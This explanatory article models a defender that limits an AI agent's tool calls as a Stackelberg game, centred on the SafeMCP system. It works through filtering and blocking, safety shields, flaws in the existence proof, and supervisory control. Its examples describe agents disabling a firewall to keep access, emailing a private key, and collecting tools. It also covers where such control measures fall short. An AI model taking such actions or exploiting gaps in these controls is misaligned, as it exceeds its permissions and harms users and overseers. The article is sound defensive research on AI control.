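# Limiting an AI agent's actions as a Stackelberg game, and what the cooperative version assumes

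## What is a Stackelberg game, and how does it apply to an AI agent with tools?

In game theory, a Stackelberg game is a model of two players who choose one after the other. The first player, the leader, commits to a choice. The second, the follower, sees that choice and then makes the choice that is best for itself. The game is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose 1934 book *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (Market Structure and Equilibrium) described markets in which one firm sets its output first and its rivals then set theirs. The first firm profits from moving first because it can produce a large quantity, knowing that the lower price will lead its rivals to produce less.

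The model has since spread beyond markets. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes how police at Los Angeles airport used it to place checkpoints and how the US Federal Air Marshals used it to assign marshals to flights. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents. The leader is defensive software that decides which actions an agent may take, and the follower is the agent, which picks the best allowed action for its task.

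### Moving first

Korzhyk and colleagues give a small game in which going first changes the result. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose both players choose at the same time. The leader plays a, because row a gives the leader more than row b in either column (1 rather than 0 in c, and 3 rather than 2 in d). The follower can work this out and plays c, which gives the follower 1 against a, while d gives 0. Each player therefore gets 1. The pair a and c is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

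When the leader moves first, we can solve the game by working backwards from the follower's move, a procedure called backward induction that also works for larger games. The follower's best response to each row is the choice that gives the follower the highest payoff, which is c against a and d against b. The leader is therefore choosing between a payoff of 1 (a, then c) and 2 (b, then d), and takes b, even though that row looked worse whatever the follower did. *A Stackelberg Security Investment Game for Voltage Stability of Power Systems* (2020) uses a modified version of backward induction to decide how the defender of an electricity grid should spread its spending over control devices, given an attacker's best response to each possible spread.

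The leader keeps its advantage only while it is committed to its choice. Once the follower has settled on d, the leader would rather switch to a and get 3. A follower who expects that switch goes back to c, and the leader loses its advantage. The follower must therefore be able to see the leader's choice, and the leader must be unable to change it secretly afterwards, so an announcement alone is not enough.

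Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the two players also need different knowledge. The leader has to know the follower's payoffs to predict the response, while the follower needs to know only what the leader has done, not why. A defender facing an AI agent therefore doesn't have to explain its purposes to the agent, but it does have to predict what the agent will do, and a language model's payoffs are not given in advance. Zhu (2025), in *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, lists full knowledge of the follower and full rationality among the classical assumptions that real settings often violate.

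### When the follower is indifferent

A leader may commit to a lottery instead of a single row, playing a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p. The follower then expects p from column c and 1 − p from column d, so it picks d whenever p is below one half. When the follower picks d, the leader expects 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which grows with p. The leader therefore wants the highest p that doesn't make the follower switch to c. That points to p = 1/2 and a payoff of 2.5, which is better than the leader gets from committing to either row alone.

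At exactly one half, however, the follower expects 0.5 from both columns. The leader gets 2.5 if the follower picks d, but only 0.5 if it picks c. Both are best responses, so predicting the outcome requires a tie-breaking convention. Under the strong (or optimistic) convention, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Under the weak (or pessimistic) one, the follower picks whichever tied response is worst for the leader.

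Korzhyk and colleagues adopt the strong convention even where the follower is an attacker, though it looks too generous for that case. They do so because the leader can usually shift the odds a little, say to p = 0.49, so that d is strictly better for the follower, and lose almost nothing (2.49 in place of 2.5). Under the weak convention the same game has no best p, because the leader's payoff rises as p approaches one half but drops sharply at one half itself. Zhu's definition of equilibrium nevertheless assumes the follower chooses whichever of its best responses is worst for the leader. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (Petruzziello, Fioravanti and Oliva, 2026), which studies how a group of drones can hem in one that an attacker has hijacked, makes the same assumption. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the choice of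 convention makes no difference, because all the follower's best responses leave the leader with the same payoff. This fact underlies the single game value in *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (2026).

A defender that works by removing actions cannot shift odds in this way, since a tool is either available or not. Instead, if the agent is indifferent between two actions, the defender can entirely remove the one it dislikes, provided it has noticed the tie.

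### States, rewards and Q-values

The game in the table ends after each player moves once, but an agent working on a task acts many times, and each action changes what comes next. The usual description of such a process starts with a state, s, which holds everything about the present situation that affects the future, such as which files exist, which accounts are open, and which settings are on. In each state the agent takes an action, a. The transition probability ℙ(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward, R(s, a), is a number that scores the step, and in Wang and colleagues' model it reflects the user's instruction. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

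With these in hand one can say how good an action is, counting its consequences. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes the action now and follows a given policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = 𝔼[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all possible random outcomes. (Wang and colleagues count the powers of γ from the start of the task instead of from the present step. This multiplies all Q-values at a given step by the same factor, so their order does not change.) A follower that maximises its Q-value plays a best response in a game played over time.

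Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that obtains an administrator's tools and switches off a firewall to keep its access. When the defender withholds that tool, the agent configures specific ports instead. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that switching off the firewall completes the task at once for a reward of 10, while opening a single port earns the same reward one step later. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values are 10 and 9, so the agent switches off the firewall. Suppose also that switching it off creates a 5% chance of a break-in. The transition probabilities include that chance, but the reward scores only the task, so the Q-value stays at 10 and the agent makes the same choice, even with no ill will. Without the firewall tool, its best response is to open the port, which has a Q-value 1 lower.

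### Tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes a model with no tools as suggesting a list of steps, which the user carries out by hand. An LLM agent is a model that runs in a loop with software that can carry out steps for it. The software gives the model a description of the available tools, such as a database search or a program that sends email. The model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names one tool and fills in its inputs. The software runs the tool and adds the result to what the model reads next, and the loop repeats. In the terms of the last section, the tool call is the action, and the agent learns something about the new state from the result.

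Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common format for this exchange. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), developers download its main software libraries close to half a billion times a month. A server provides the tools, and the application around the model includes a client that connects to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, gives a simple example. The client requests the list of tools, and the server returns one, get_weather, with a note that it needs a location. The model selects it, the client sends the call with "New York" as the location, and the server returns the weather, 72°F and partly cloudy. A call to an unknown tool produces an error.

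Since the server supplies the list, whoever runs the server can decide which tools the agent sees. This gives a defender the leader's position, because the agent chooses after reading the list. For the list to be a commitment, the server must also refuse calls to tools it has left out, since a model might know a missing tool's name from documentation or an earlier list. The specification requires servers to have access controls. The list is also coarse. The same page describes a tool called execute_sql, which runs database commands, and a single entry like this can cover both a harmless search and the deletion of a table. To permit one and forbid the other, a defender has to inspect the inputs when the call arrives.

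Under the current version of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026, a server may change its list of tools over time and may show different tools to callers with different permissions, but it must not vary the list from connection to connection or as a side effect of earlier requests. Older versions allowed such variation, and Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, gives the example of a database server that reveals its search tools only after the agent has called a connection tool. Alexander proposed the ban largely for efficiency, because if any list might depend on earlier requests, an application that starts many short-lived agents has to fetch every server's list again for each of them.

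Wang and colleagues published a month before the change, and their defender does roughly what the new rule forbids. After each tool call, it uses the history of calls to decide which tools to offer next. Taken literally, the rule prevents a conforming server from doing this through the ordinary tool list. The defender could instead run in the client application, which can still show the model fewer tools than the server offers, or it could issue the agent different permissions as the task proceeds. The server could also list every tool and refuse bad calls, which is close to Alexander's own advice for the database case, but then the agent chooses from the full list and learns of a limit only when a call is refused. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol.

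### What a leader can change

A leader can influence a follower by changing the follower's payoffs, information or available actions. In the 2×2 game, the leader's choice of row determined the follower's payoff for each column. Zhu mentions incentive design as a standard use of Stackelberg models, and a defender could try it by penalizing the agent for switching off the firewall. If the agent's Q-values are 10 for switching it off and 9 for leaving it on, a penalty of 3 is enough to change its choice but 0.5 is not, so the defender has to know the gap between the two values. The defender also has to trust that the agent will take the penalty into account.

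The leader in Zhu's own model tries to influence the follower by sending a message, which in his case study is a fraudulent email. The recipient reads it and decides what to do. A defender could likewise tell the agent that the firewall protects customer records. The agent can still take any action, and the outcome depends on whether it believes the warning and gives it any weight.

Wang and colleagues' defender changes which actions are available to the agent. If the defender has found every action that would switch off the firewall and the server blocks them all, even an agent that wanted the firewall off could not switch it off. The gap between 10 and 9 then no longer matters, and neither does what the agent believes. The agent's payoffs still determine what it does with the remaining actions. It will open the port if it cares about the task, but otherwise it may leave the port shut and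 the user's job undone.

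## How does the model of a defender that limits an agent's actions work?

Wang and colleagues write their game as a list of six objects:

G = ⟨S, A, Φ, ℙ, R, γ⟩

The last section introduced three parts of the model: the transition probabilities ℙ, the reward R for the user's task, and the discount factor γ. S is the set of all states, and A is the set of all actions, which for an agent with tools means every call it could make. For each state s, Φ (the Greek letter phi) gives the allowed set Φ(s), the actions the agent may take there. The defender, a program called SafeMCP, moves by choosing Φ(s), and the agent then chooses an action from that set.

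The list contains only one reward function, and it scores the user's task. The defender has no payoff of its own, so the model doesn't assign a number to the harm of a catastrophe. It represents safety by classifying the states instead.

### Safe, critical and unsafe states

In a failure state, the catastrophe has already happened. In a safe state, no action in A can lead directly to failure. In a critical state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but at least one action could lead to failure. Wang and colleagues give several samples of SafeMCP's output with these labels. An agent that has just generated a picture for an educational video is in a safe state, while one that has just created an Ethereum cryptocurrency account is in a critical state. The second agent now holds the account's private key, and its next steps include emailing that key.

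The unsafe states are the failure states plus every state from which failure is inevitable:

S_unsafe = S_fail ∪ {s | every a in Φ(s) has ℙ(s′ ∈ S_unsafe | s, a) = 1}

Suppose an agent has ordered the deletion of a database in an hour's time, and nobody can cancel the order. The data still exists, but the state is already unsafe, because whatever the agent does next leads towards the deletion. The definition refers to itself so that it can reach back over several steps like this. (It asks for the largest set that fits the description, which causes trouble in the existence proof that the next section checks.)

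The definitions overlap. During most of that hour, no single action leads directly to failure, so the state also meets the definition of a safe state. SafeMCP gives each state only one label, which makes sense only if "unsafe" overrides the other two. It also applies its labels more broadly than the definitions. In one sample, it labels a user's Facebook post regretting a friend's expulsion for cheating as unsafe because the post could damage reputations, which is a possible harm but hardly a catastrophe.

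### The two players' rules

The leader's rule, equation 1 in the paper, defines the safe allowed set:

Φ*(s) = {a ∈ A | ℙ(s′ ∈ S_unsafe | s, a) = 0}

In words, the defender allows every action that has no chance of making the next state, s′, unsafe. The follower's rule, equation 2, is a best response within that set:

a* = arg max Q(s, a), over all a in Φ*(s)

Here "arg max" means the action with the highest Q-value. Wang and colleagues call the pair (Φ*(s), a*) a Safe Stackelberg Equilibrium. In practice, the language model chooses an action by reasoning about the task, and nobody computes the Q-values.

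In the last section's 2×2 game, the leader had to predict the follower's response before choosing a row. Equation 1 requires no such prediction because it contains only the effects of actions on the world, not the reward or the Q-value. If the defender computes Φ*(s) exactly and enforces it, no allowed action can make the next state unsafe, whatever the agent's goals are. Only equation 2 depends on those goals.

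### The firewall example

This example reuses the firewall case from the last section, with new invented payoffs and the added option of reporting. An agent has to make a service reachable from outside a company's network, but a firewall blocks access. The agent can open one port, disable the firewall, or report the obstacle to the user. It earns a reward of 8 for opening the port, 10 for disabling the firewall (which is quicker) and 3 for reporting. Disabling the firewall always leads to a data breach, which means a loss of 100 for the defender, and the other two actions carry no risk. The game ends after one action, so each action's Q-value equals its reward.

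In symbols, Φ : S → 2^A. The expression 2^A is the usual notation for the power set of A, the collection of all its subsets, and the arrow means that Φ picks one of these subsets for each state. The notation comes from counting. To build a subset, one decides for each action whether it is in or out, so three actions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 subsets. The defender therefore has eight possible moves:

| Allowed set | Agent's best response | Agent's reward | Cost to defender |
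|---|---|---|---|
| open port, disable firewall, report | disable firewall | 10 | 100 |
| open port, disable firewall | disable firewall | 10 | 100 |
| disable firewall, report | disable firewall | 10 | 100 |
| disable firewall | disable firewall | 10 | 100 |
| open port, report | open port | 8 | 0 |
| open port | open port | 8 | 0 |
| report | report | 3 | 0 |
| (empty) | none | 0 | 0 |

Equation 1 gives Φ* = {open port, report}, the largest of the four sets that prevent the breach. The agent opens the port and earns 8, which is 2 less than it would have earned without a defender.

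A defender that knew the agent's rewards could offer the port alone and get the same result. If it didn't know them, it might offer only the report and leave the user 5 worse off. A defender that allows every safe action doesn't need to know which one the task needs or search through the subsets of actions. Wang and colleagues built a test environment with 80 invented tools, which have about 10²⁴ subsets. Equation 1 applies to each action separately, so it requires only 80 checks if we treat each tool as one action.

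The threshold of zero is strict. Suppose disabling the firewall led to a breach only 1% of the time. The expected loss would be 1, which is less than the extra 2 the agent gains over opening the port. A defender that weighed gains against losses would allow this, but equation 1 still forbids it. In a real network, an open port also carries a small risk of a break-in, so equation 1 read literally would forbid that too and leave only the report. A practical defender needs a threshold above zero, which the model doesn't specify.

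### Three meanings of "power"

Wang and colleagues use "power" for the allowed set, so an agent is more powerful in a state where it has more tools. In mathematics, the power set of A is the collection of all subsets of A, which here are the allowed sets that the defender could choose. Their proof mixes the two meanings when it calls Φ*(s) the "optimal safe power set", though Φ*(s) is only one member of the power set of A.

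A third meaning comes from the research on power-seeking that they cite as a reason for concern. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × 𝔼[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

To calculate it, one draws a random reward function and finds V*, the highest total discounted reward an agent could expect from state s. One then subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent gets that without doing anything. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, and 𝔼 means the average over all the reward functions one might draw.

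Counting an agent's actions can rank two situations differently from POWER. Suppose an agent has ten tools on a frozen server, where every call times out and changes nothing. On a second server it has only two tools, one that leaves a service off and one that switches it on permanently. Each possible state has a random reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On the frozen server the agent receives the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. On the second server it can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward, and the higher of two such draws averages 2/3. Turner and colleagues calculate these values for a state that no action can leave and for a state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there. The frozen server therefore gives the agent less POWER, even though it offers five times as many actions.

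The difference matters when a defender removes tools. If the agent also has a general tool that runs any system command, removing disable_firewall shortens the tool list, but the agent can still reach all the same states. Equation 1 handles this correctly because it evaluates each action by the states it leads to.

POWER has its own weakness because it depends on the distribution from which reward functions are drawn. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only reward lies in an inescapable state, that state has the most POWER. They therefore state their main results for most reward functions, and prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most make it optimal to keep options open. This gives some reason to expect agents to collect tools, though the proofs cover only optimal agents in environments with finitely many states.

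Neither measure appears in equation 1. Despite the game's name, the leader's rule limits risk rather than power. It lets an agent with 80 harmless tools keep them all, but takes away an agent's only tool if that tool is dangerous.

### The algorithm, step by step

Equation 1 assumes that the defender knows where every action leads. SafeMCP has to predict this with a world model, a learned predictor of the next state. Wang and colleagues call their procedure Algorithm 1. In the firewall case it runs as follows:

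1. The agent asks which tools it has. SafeMCP sends the full list, minus any tools that it decided to withhold during the previous step.
2. The agent chooses a tool and sends the call. Here it logs in to an administrator's account.
3. Before the call runs, SafeMCP predicts the state that it would lead to, using the call and the history of the task. It predicts that the agent will have the administrator's tools.
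4. SafeMCP labels the predicted state safe, critical or unsafe. This one is critical, because one of the new tools disables the firewall.
5. SafeMCP lists the tools that would lead from the predicted state to an unsafe one, in this case disable_firewall.
6. If the label is unsafe, SafeMCP blocks the call and sends the agent an error. Otherwise the server runs the call, and the procedure starts again with the shorter list. The agent finds the tool for opening ports but not the one for disabling the firewall.

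SafeMCP prepares each tool list one step ahead, from a predicted state. It adds the real result of the call to the history and uses it for the next prediction, but doesn't redo the list before the agent chooses from it. If the prediction was wrong, a dangerous tool may be on the list, though the check in step 6 can still block a call to it. The algorithm doesn't specify a filter for the first step, so the agent presumably starts with every tool, and only the step 6 check protects against a bad first call.

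Two of the sample outputs show filtering and blocking on similar tasks, where an agent controls the smart lock of a house during the user's party. In the first, the agent searches the guest records for "Emily". SafeMCP predicts that three people will match and withholds the tool that grants access, so the agent can't let in the wrong one. In the second, that tool is already missing, so the agent turns to the tool that revokes access and tries to use it on several guests called Sarah without checking who they are. SafeMCP predicts that legitimate guests would lose their access and blocks the call. It also adds the revoking tool to the list of tools to withhold next, which stops the agent from retrying the call.

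SafeMCP withholds whole tools, so its filter is as coarse as the tool lists in the last section. In another sample, the user wants the lock's access history sent to a property manager. Once the agent requests the history, SafeMCP withholds the email tool for the next step. This prevents a leak to the wrong person, but it also blocks the email the user asked for. Under equation 1, the allowed set could include an email to the right address and exclude one to the wrong address.

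### Filtering and blocking

Wang and colleagues contrast their approach with existing guardrails, programs that check an action after the agent has chosen it. Let π_Agent(s, X) stand for the agent's choice from a set X in state s. Their equations 3 and 4 then become:

Blocking: a* = Block(π_Agent(s, A))

Filtering: a* = π_Agent(s, Filter(A))

The defender can limit the agent's actions by blocking or by filtering, and the paper uses the word "Filter" in both cases. With blocking, the agent chooses from the full set of actions, A, and the guardrail either passes the choice or returns a refusal. With filtering, the defender first reduces A, and the agent chooses from what remains.

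In the firewall example, both methods prevent the breach. With blocking, the agent tries to disable the firewall, is refused and earns nothing, while with filtering it opens the port and earns 8. If the defender's judgements are the same, the order of moves affects only usefulness.

The gap is this large because equation 3 treats a refusal as the end of the task. When SafeMCP itself blocks a call, it returns an error and the agent can try something else. Research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, offers further alternatives. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a "post-posed shield", a component that passes the agent's action on if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. In the basic version, the designer fixes the replacement arbitrarily in advance. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, in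 which case the shield takes the first safe one. Applied to the firewall example, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Action carried out | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Block and end the task | none | 0 |
| Block and let the agent choose again | open port | 8, after a wasted call |
| Replace with a fixed safe action | open port or report | 8 or 3 |
| Replace with the first safe action in the agent's ranking | open port | 8 |
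| Filter | open port | 8 |

Filtering is therefore much better than a refusal that ends the task, but only slightly better than one after which the agent tries again.

The methods also need the same knowledge. According to *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), a designer who can build a shield that returns the set of safe actions needs no further information to build a post-posed one, which outputs one action from that set. But filtering is harder than blocking when the defender has to predict, because the defender must anticipate what the agent might do with every tool instead of examining one call with its actual inputs, such as an email to a particular address. This is a good reason for SafeMCP to block calls as well as filter tools.

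Equation 4 also assumes that the agent chooses well from the shorter list. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a simpler filter for agents that choose at random with fixed probabilities. The filter marks each action in a state with 1 (allowed) or 0 (not allowed), which carries the same information as Φ. It then sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to one. Suppose an agent would disable the firewall 70% of the time, open the port 20% of the time and report 10% of the time. After filtering, it opens the port two thirds of the time and reports one third of the time, for an average reward of about 6.3. A language model may not keep these proportions, because the tool list is part of its input and a different list can change its reasoning. According to the same paper, errors in the filter can also discard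 the best safe action.

Some evidence from reinforcement learning favours imposing the limits during training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained under a shield learned strategies close to the best possible within its limits, in simulations of systems such as a car's cruise control and an oil pump. If the shield is added only after training, the agent may already have learned a strategy that depends on unsafe actions, so the interference can do more damage. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that a shield that intervenes only when the agent is about to act unsafely can make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region.

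This evidence applies only partly to SafeMCP. The advantage in the first of these studies came from training under the limits, whereas SafeMCP works with agents that trained without them and have to adapt on the spot by reading a shorter list. Wang and colleagues also change two things at once when they compare equations 3 and 4. Their defender acts earlier than the guardrail, and it predicts what will happen instead of following a fixed safety policy. A guardrail with the same predictions could recognise the same dangers, so comparing the complete systems can't show how much of any difference comes from filtering early.

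### How SafeMCP learns to predict

SafeMCP is a language model that Wang and colleagues made by training the openly available Qwen3-8B in three stages. In the first stage, the model learns from recorded tool use to predict the next state and to name the unsafe actions and states that may follow. The researchers made dangerous examples by altering harmless recordings at key points so that the agent gained more power. In the second stage, the model is trained on 2,000 examples of written-out reasoning, divided equally between safe, critical and unsafe states. It learns to give the predicted state, its label and the tools to withhold, in that order. The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model receives one reward for the correct label and another that falls as its list of withheld tools departs from the correct one, whether it missed a dangerous tool or withheld a harmless one. A third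 reward, as large as the one for a correct label, is for keeping to the format, which includes withholding at least one tool whenever the label is critical or unsafe.

The "correct" list in the third stage contains only the tools that the agent used during the unsafe part of the recording, so it isn't the complement of Φ*(s). If the agent caused a breach with disable_firewall, the list includes that tool but not the general command tool, which could have done the same damage. A model that also withheld the command tool would apparently lose reward for removing a safe tool. The reward also trades off missed dangers against needless removals, using constants that the researchers set, whereas equation 1 doesn't allow this tradeoff.

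## Does a safe equilibrium always exist?

A Safe Stackelberg Equilibrium consists of a safe allowed set and the agent's best action within it, so it exists only if that set contains at least one action. Wang and colleagues claim in Proposition 1 that every state s that isn't unsafe has a safe action, meaning some action a with ℙ(s′ ∈ S_unsafe | s, a) = 0. They add in Theorem 1 that an equilibrium exists if the set of actions A is finite.

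By Proposition 1, some action has no chance of leading to an unsafe state. Under Equation 1, Φ*(s) includes every such action, so it isn't empty. It is also finite, because it is a subset of the finite set A. A finite, non-empty set of actions must contain at least one action a* whose Q-value is at least as high as all the others.

Wang and colleagues justify the last step with the Extreme Value Theorem, which concerns continuous functions on an interval, not a finite list of tools. The slip is harmless because the finite case requires no theorem, only finite Q-values, which bounded rewards and γ below 1 guarantee. The weak point is Proposition 1, which doesn't follow from the definition of an unsafe state, although Wang and colleagues say it does.

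### The largest set contains every state

S_unsafe, as defined in the last section, is the largest set consisting of the failure states and all states where every action in Φ(s) is certain to lead into the set.

The set of all states, S, fits the definition, because whatever the agent does in any state, the next state is certain to be in S. No set of states is larger than S, so every state is unsafe, including the one in which the agent has just made a picture for an educational video. Proposition 1 is then true only because there are no safe states for it to apply to, and equation 1 allows no action in any state.

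The definition needs the smallest set instead. The first round of building it starts with S_fail and adds every state from which all actions lead there with certainty. Each later round adds every state from which all actions lead with certainty into the enlarged set, until none are left to add. If a database will be deleted in an hour and nobody can cancel the order, the first round adds the last moment before the deletion, and later rounds add earlier moments, back to when the order was given.

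The largest and smallest sets differ for a server that is permanently off. The agent can only wait, which leaves the server off. The largest set includes this state because waiting is certain to lead back to the same state, which is in the set. The smallest set excludes it because no path leads from it to a failure.

The definition also has a problem because it depends on Φ(s), which the defender chooses. If the defender offers no actions, the condition on the actions in Φ(s) holds automatically, so a harmless state counts as unsafe. Replacing Φ(s) with the full set A fixes this.

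### A risk that is neither zero nor certain

Proposition 1 can fail even with the smallest set. Any state outside that set has at least one action whose chance of leading into the set is below 1, but Proposition 1 requires an action whose chance is exactly 0.

A state s with only one action gives a counterexample if that action leads to failure with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a harmless state where nothing more happens. The state s isn't unsafe, because failure isn't certain. But Φ*(s) is empty, because the only action has a chance of failure above 0. So there is no a*, and hence no equilibrium.

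A real agent can usually decline to act, but declining can also cause harm, so adding "do nothing" to the list of actions doesn't make the proposition hold. Suppose an agent looks after a computer with a failing hard disk. Copying the data strains the disk and destroys it 10% of the time. If the agent waits for a technician, the disk fails first 50% of the time, so neither choice has zero risk. *From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that steers a car towards an obstacle at high speed, where refusing to steer can cause the accident.

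The definition also misses some failures that are certain in the long run. If the action in the counterexample instead returned the agent to the same state whenever it didn't cause a failure, the agent would eventually fail with probability 1, because it has no other action. The smallest set would still leave this state out, because no single step is certain to fail.

### Two repairs and what they cost

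One fix is to assume that the world is deterministic, meaning that each action in a given state leads to exactly one next state. Every probability is then 0 or 1, so an action that isn't certain to fail never fails, and Proposition 1 holds. This assumption fits a calculator better than networked tools, because network calls can time out and other people can edit the same files.

The other repair changes the definition. A state counts as unsafe if every action has *some* chance of leading to an unsafe state:

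S_unsafe = S_fail ∪ {s | every a in A has ℙ(s′ ∈ S_unsafe | s, a) > 0}

Again, S_unsafe must be the smallest set that fits. In any state outside it, at least one action has no chance of leading into it, as Proposition 1 requires. The original proof of Theorem 1 then works. The failing disk now counts as an unsafe state, so the theorem no longer covers it.

With this repair, an agent that starts outside S_unsafe and can take only actions in Φ* never fails and never runs out of allowed actions, whatever its goals are. Each allowed action leads to another state outside S_unsafe, where the agent again has at least one allowed action.

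The cost is that the unsafe set can spread. Suppose that even reporting a problem to the user has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and that every other action in that state is riskier. The state is then unsafe. So is any earlier state in which every action might lead to it, and so on backwards. If every action everywhere carries a small risk, all states are unsafe and the defender allows nothing. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, make the same objection to existing methods that block any action with a positive risk. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model with states, actions and transition probabilities like the one used here.)

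Heck and colleagues define safe actions so that the set of them is not empty. For each state, they find the lowest achievable probability of ever failing and count an action as safe if it keeps the probability at that level. In the failing disk example, the agent could copy the data but not wait. Where the lowest achievable probability is zero, this gives the same set as equation 1 with the repaired definition. Elsewhere, the agent still has a permitted action, but safety is no longer guaranteed.

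### Allowing a small risk

A defender could instead choose a threshold ε and allow every action whose chance of leading to an unsafe state is at most ε. If a state counts as unsafe only when every action's chance exceeds ε, the existence proof works as before. With ε at 1%, the agent can still send its report.

However, the guarantee for the whole task weakens because small risks accumulate. If each of n steps has an independent risk ε of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

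| Risk per step | Total over 50 steps | Total over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.02% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Keeping the total risk of failure to 1% over 50 steps requires a threshold of about 0.02% per step, or one in 5,000. A defender can hardly check an estimate that small by observation, because it would have to watch thousands of similar steps to see a single failure.

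The defender could also cap the total risk and let the agent decide where to take it. Heck and colleagues want such a defender to keep every agent within the cap and never interfere with an agent that would have stayed within it anyway. A defender can do both when the cap is zero. But they prove that for any cap strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no defender can do both, and their example has only five states.

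The paper's example, retold here for an agent with tools, caps the risk of failure at 50%. A task starts on server 1 or server 2 with equal probability. On either server, the agent can take a careful action, which never causes failure, or a reckless one, which always does. If the agent is reckless on only one server, its total risk is 50%, which is acceptable, but if it is reckless on both, it always fails.

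Suppose the task starts on server 1 and the agent tries the reckless action. If the defender blocks the action, it may interfere with an agent that would have been careful on server 2. If the defender allows the action, it must block the reckless action on server 2, which interferes with agents that are reckless only there. The right decision depends on what the agent would have done on the other server, which the defender never sees.

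Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A pessimistic defender assumes the worst about the server it doesn't see and blocks the reckless action on both servers. It keeps within the cap, but in their experiments such defenders allowed no more than the zero-risk method did. An optimistic defender assumes the best and allows the action on both, so it can exceed the cap. A third kind commits in advance to allowing the reckless action on only one server, for example server 1. It then can't allow anything more without exceeding the cap.

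To build a defender of this last kind, Heck and colleagues start by allowing only the safest actions. They then go through records of past behaviour and allow a recorded choice if the worst-case total risk stays within the cap. The defender can make these additions between tasks, but the guarantee can fail if it makes them during a task, even though each version of the rules would be safe by itself.

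### Events that nobody can disable

The repair that counts any chance of failure has a precedent in supervisory control, a theory that Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s for systems such as factories and databases. The system under control, called the *plant*, produces events, and a *supervisor* enables or disables them. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, explain that the plant then determines which enabled event occurs, just as the agent makes the final choice in Wang and colleagues' game. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) also uses matching notation, in which the supervisor's decision is a member of 2^E, where E is the set of events.

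Unlike the defender's problem in equation 1, a supervisor's problem explicitly includes events that the supervisor can't disable. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, call these events uncontrollable. One example is a machine breakdown, and for an AI agent another would be a different user's edit to a shared file. If an uncontrollable event could cause a failure, the supervisor has to act earlier and disable a controllable event that would make the failure possible. The basic theory contains no probabilities, so it treats unlikely events the same as likely ones. The repaired definition of an unsafe state also ignores how likely an event is.

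A supervisor that disables everything it can is often safe but useless. Wonham and colleagues explain that the theory therefore looks for the least restrictive supervisor that meets the specification. Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* reduced the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable set of legal event sequences. A set is controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. There is a unique largest set because the union of two controllable sets is also controllable. Φ*(s) is unique for a similar reason, since the union of two sets of safe actions contains only safe actions.

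Finding the answer takes a reasonable number of steps relative to the number of states, but the number of states grows quickly as components are added. Ten machines with five states each have 5¹⁰ joint states, or about ten million. An agent's files, accounts and settings can have far more combinations, so listing every state and working backwards from failure is impractical.

The supervisor also has to see what is happening. Suppose an agent can copy customer records into a folder and can publish the folder. Each action is harmless alone, but publishing after copying causes a leak. A defender that sees both can allow copying and withdraw the publishing tool afterwards. If it can't see whether the copying has happened, it must forbid one of the two from the start, and neither choice is less restrictive than the other. Wonham and colleagues report that a unique least restrictive supervisor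 need not exist when some events are hidden. A defender on one MCP server could face this problem if the agent also uses tools on other servers.

Supervisory control also has a requirement that Theorem 1 lacks. Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* defines a system as *nonblocking* if every sequence of events can continue to a completed task. In their example, a machine can be idle, working or broken down, and it completes a work cycle when it returns to idle. Theorem 1 guarantees only that at least one action is allowed at each step. An agent could meet that condition by listing the same files forever, even if it had no safe way to finish its job.

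The defender can rule this out only if it knows which states count as finished, which equation 1 doesn't specify. *Compositional and Abstraction-Based Approach for Synthesis of Edit Functions for Opacity Enforcement* (2019) explains that once the finished states are known, a least restrictive supervisor can be both safe and nonblocking. The supervisor may still have to disable everything if the specification is too strict.

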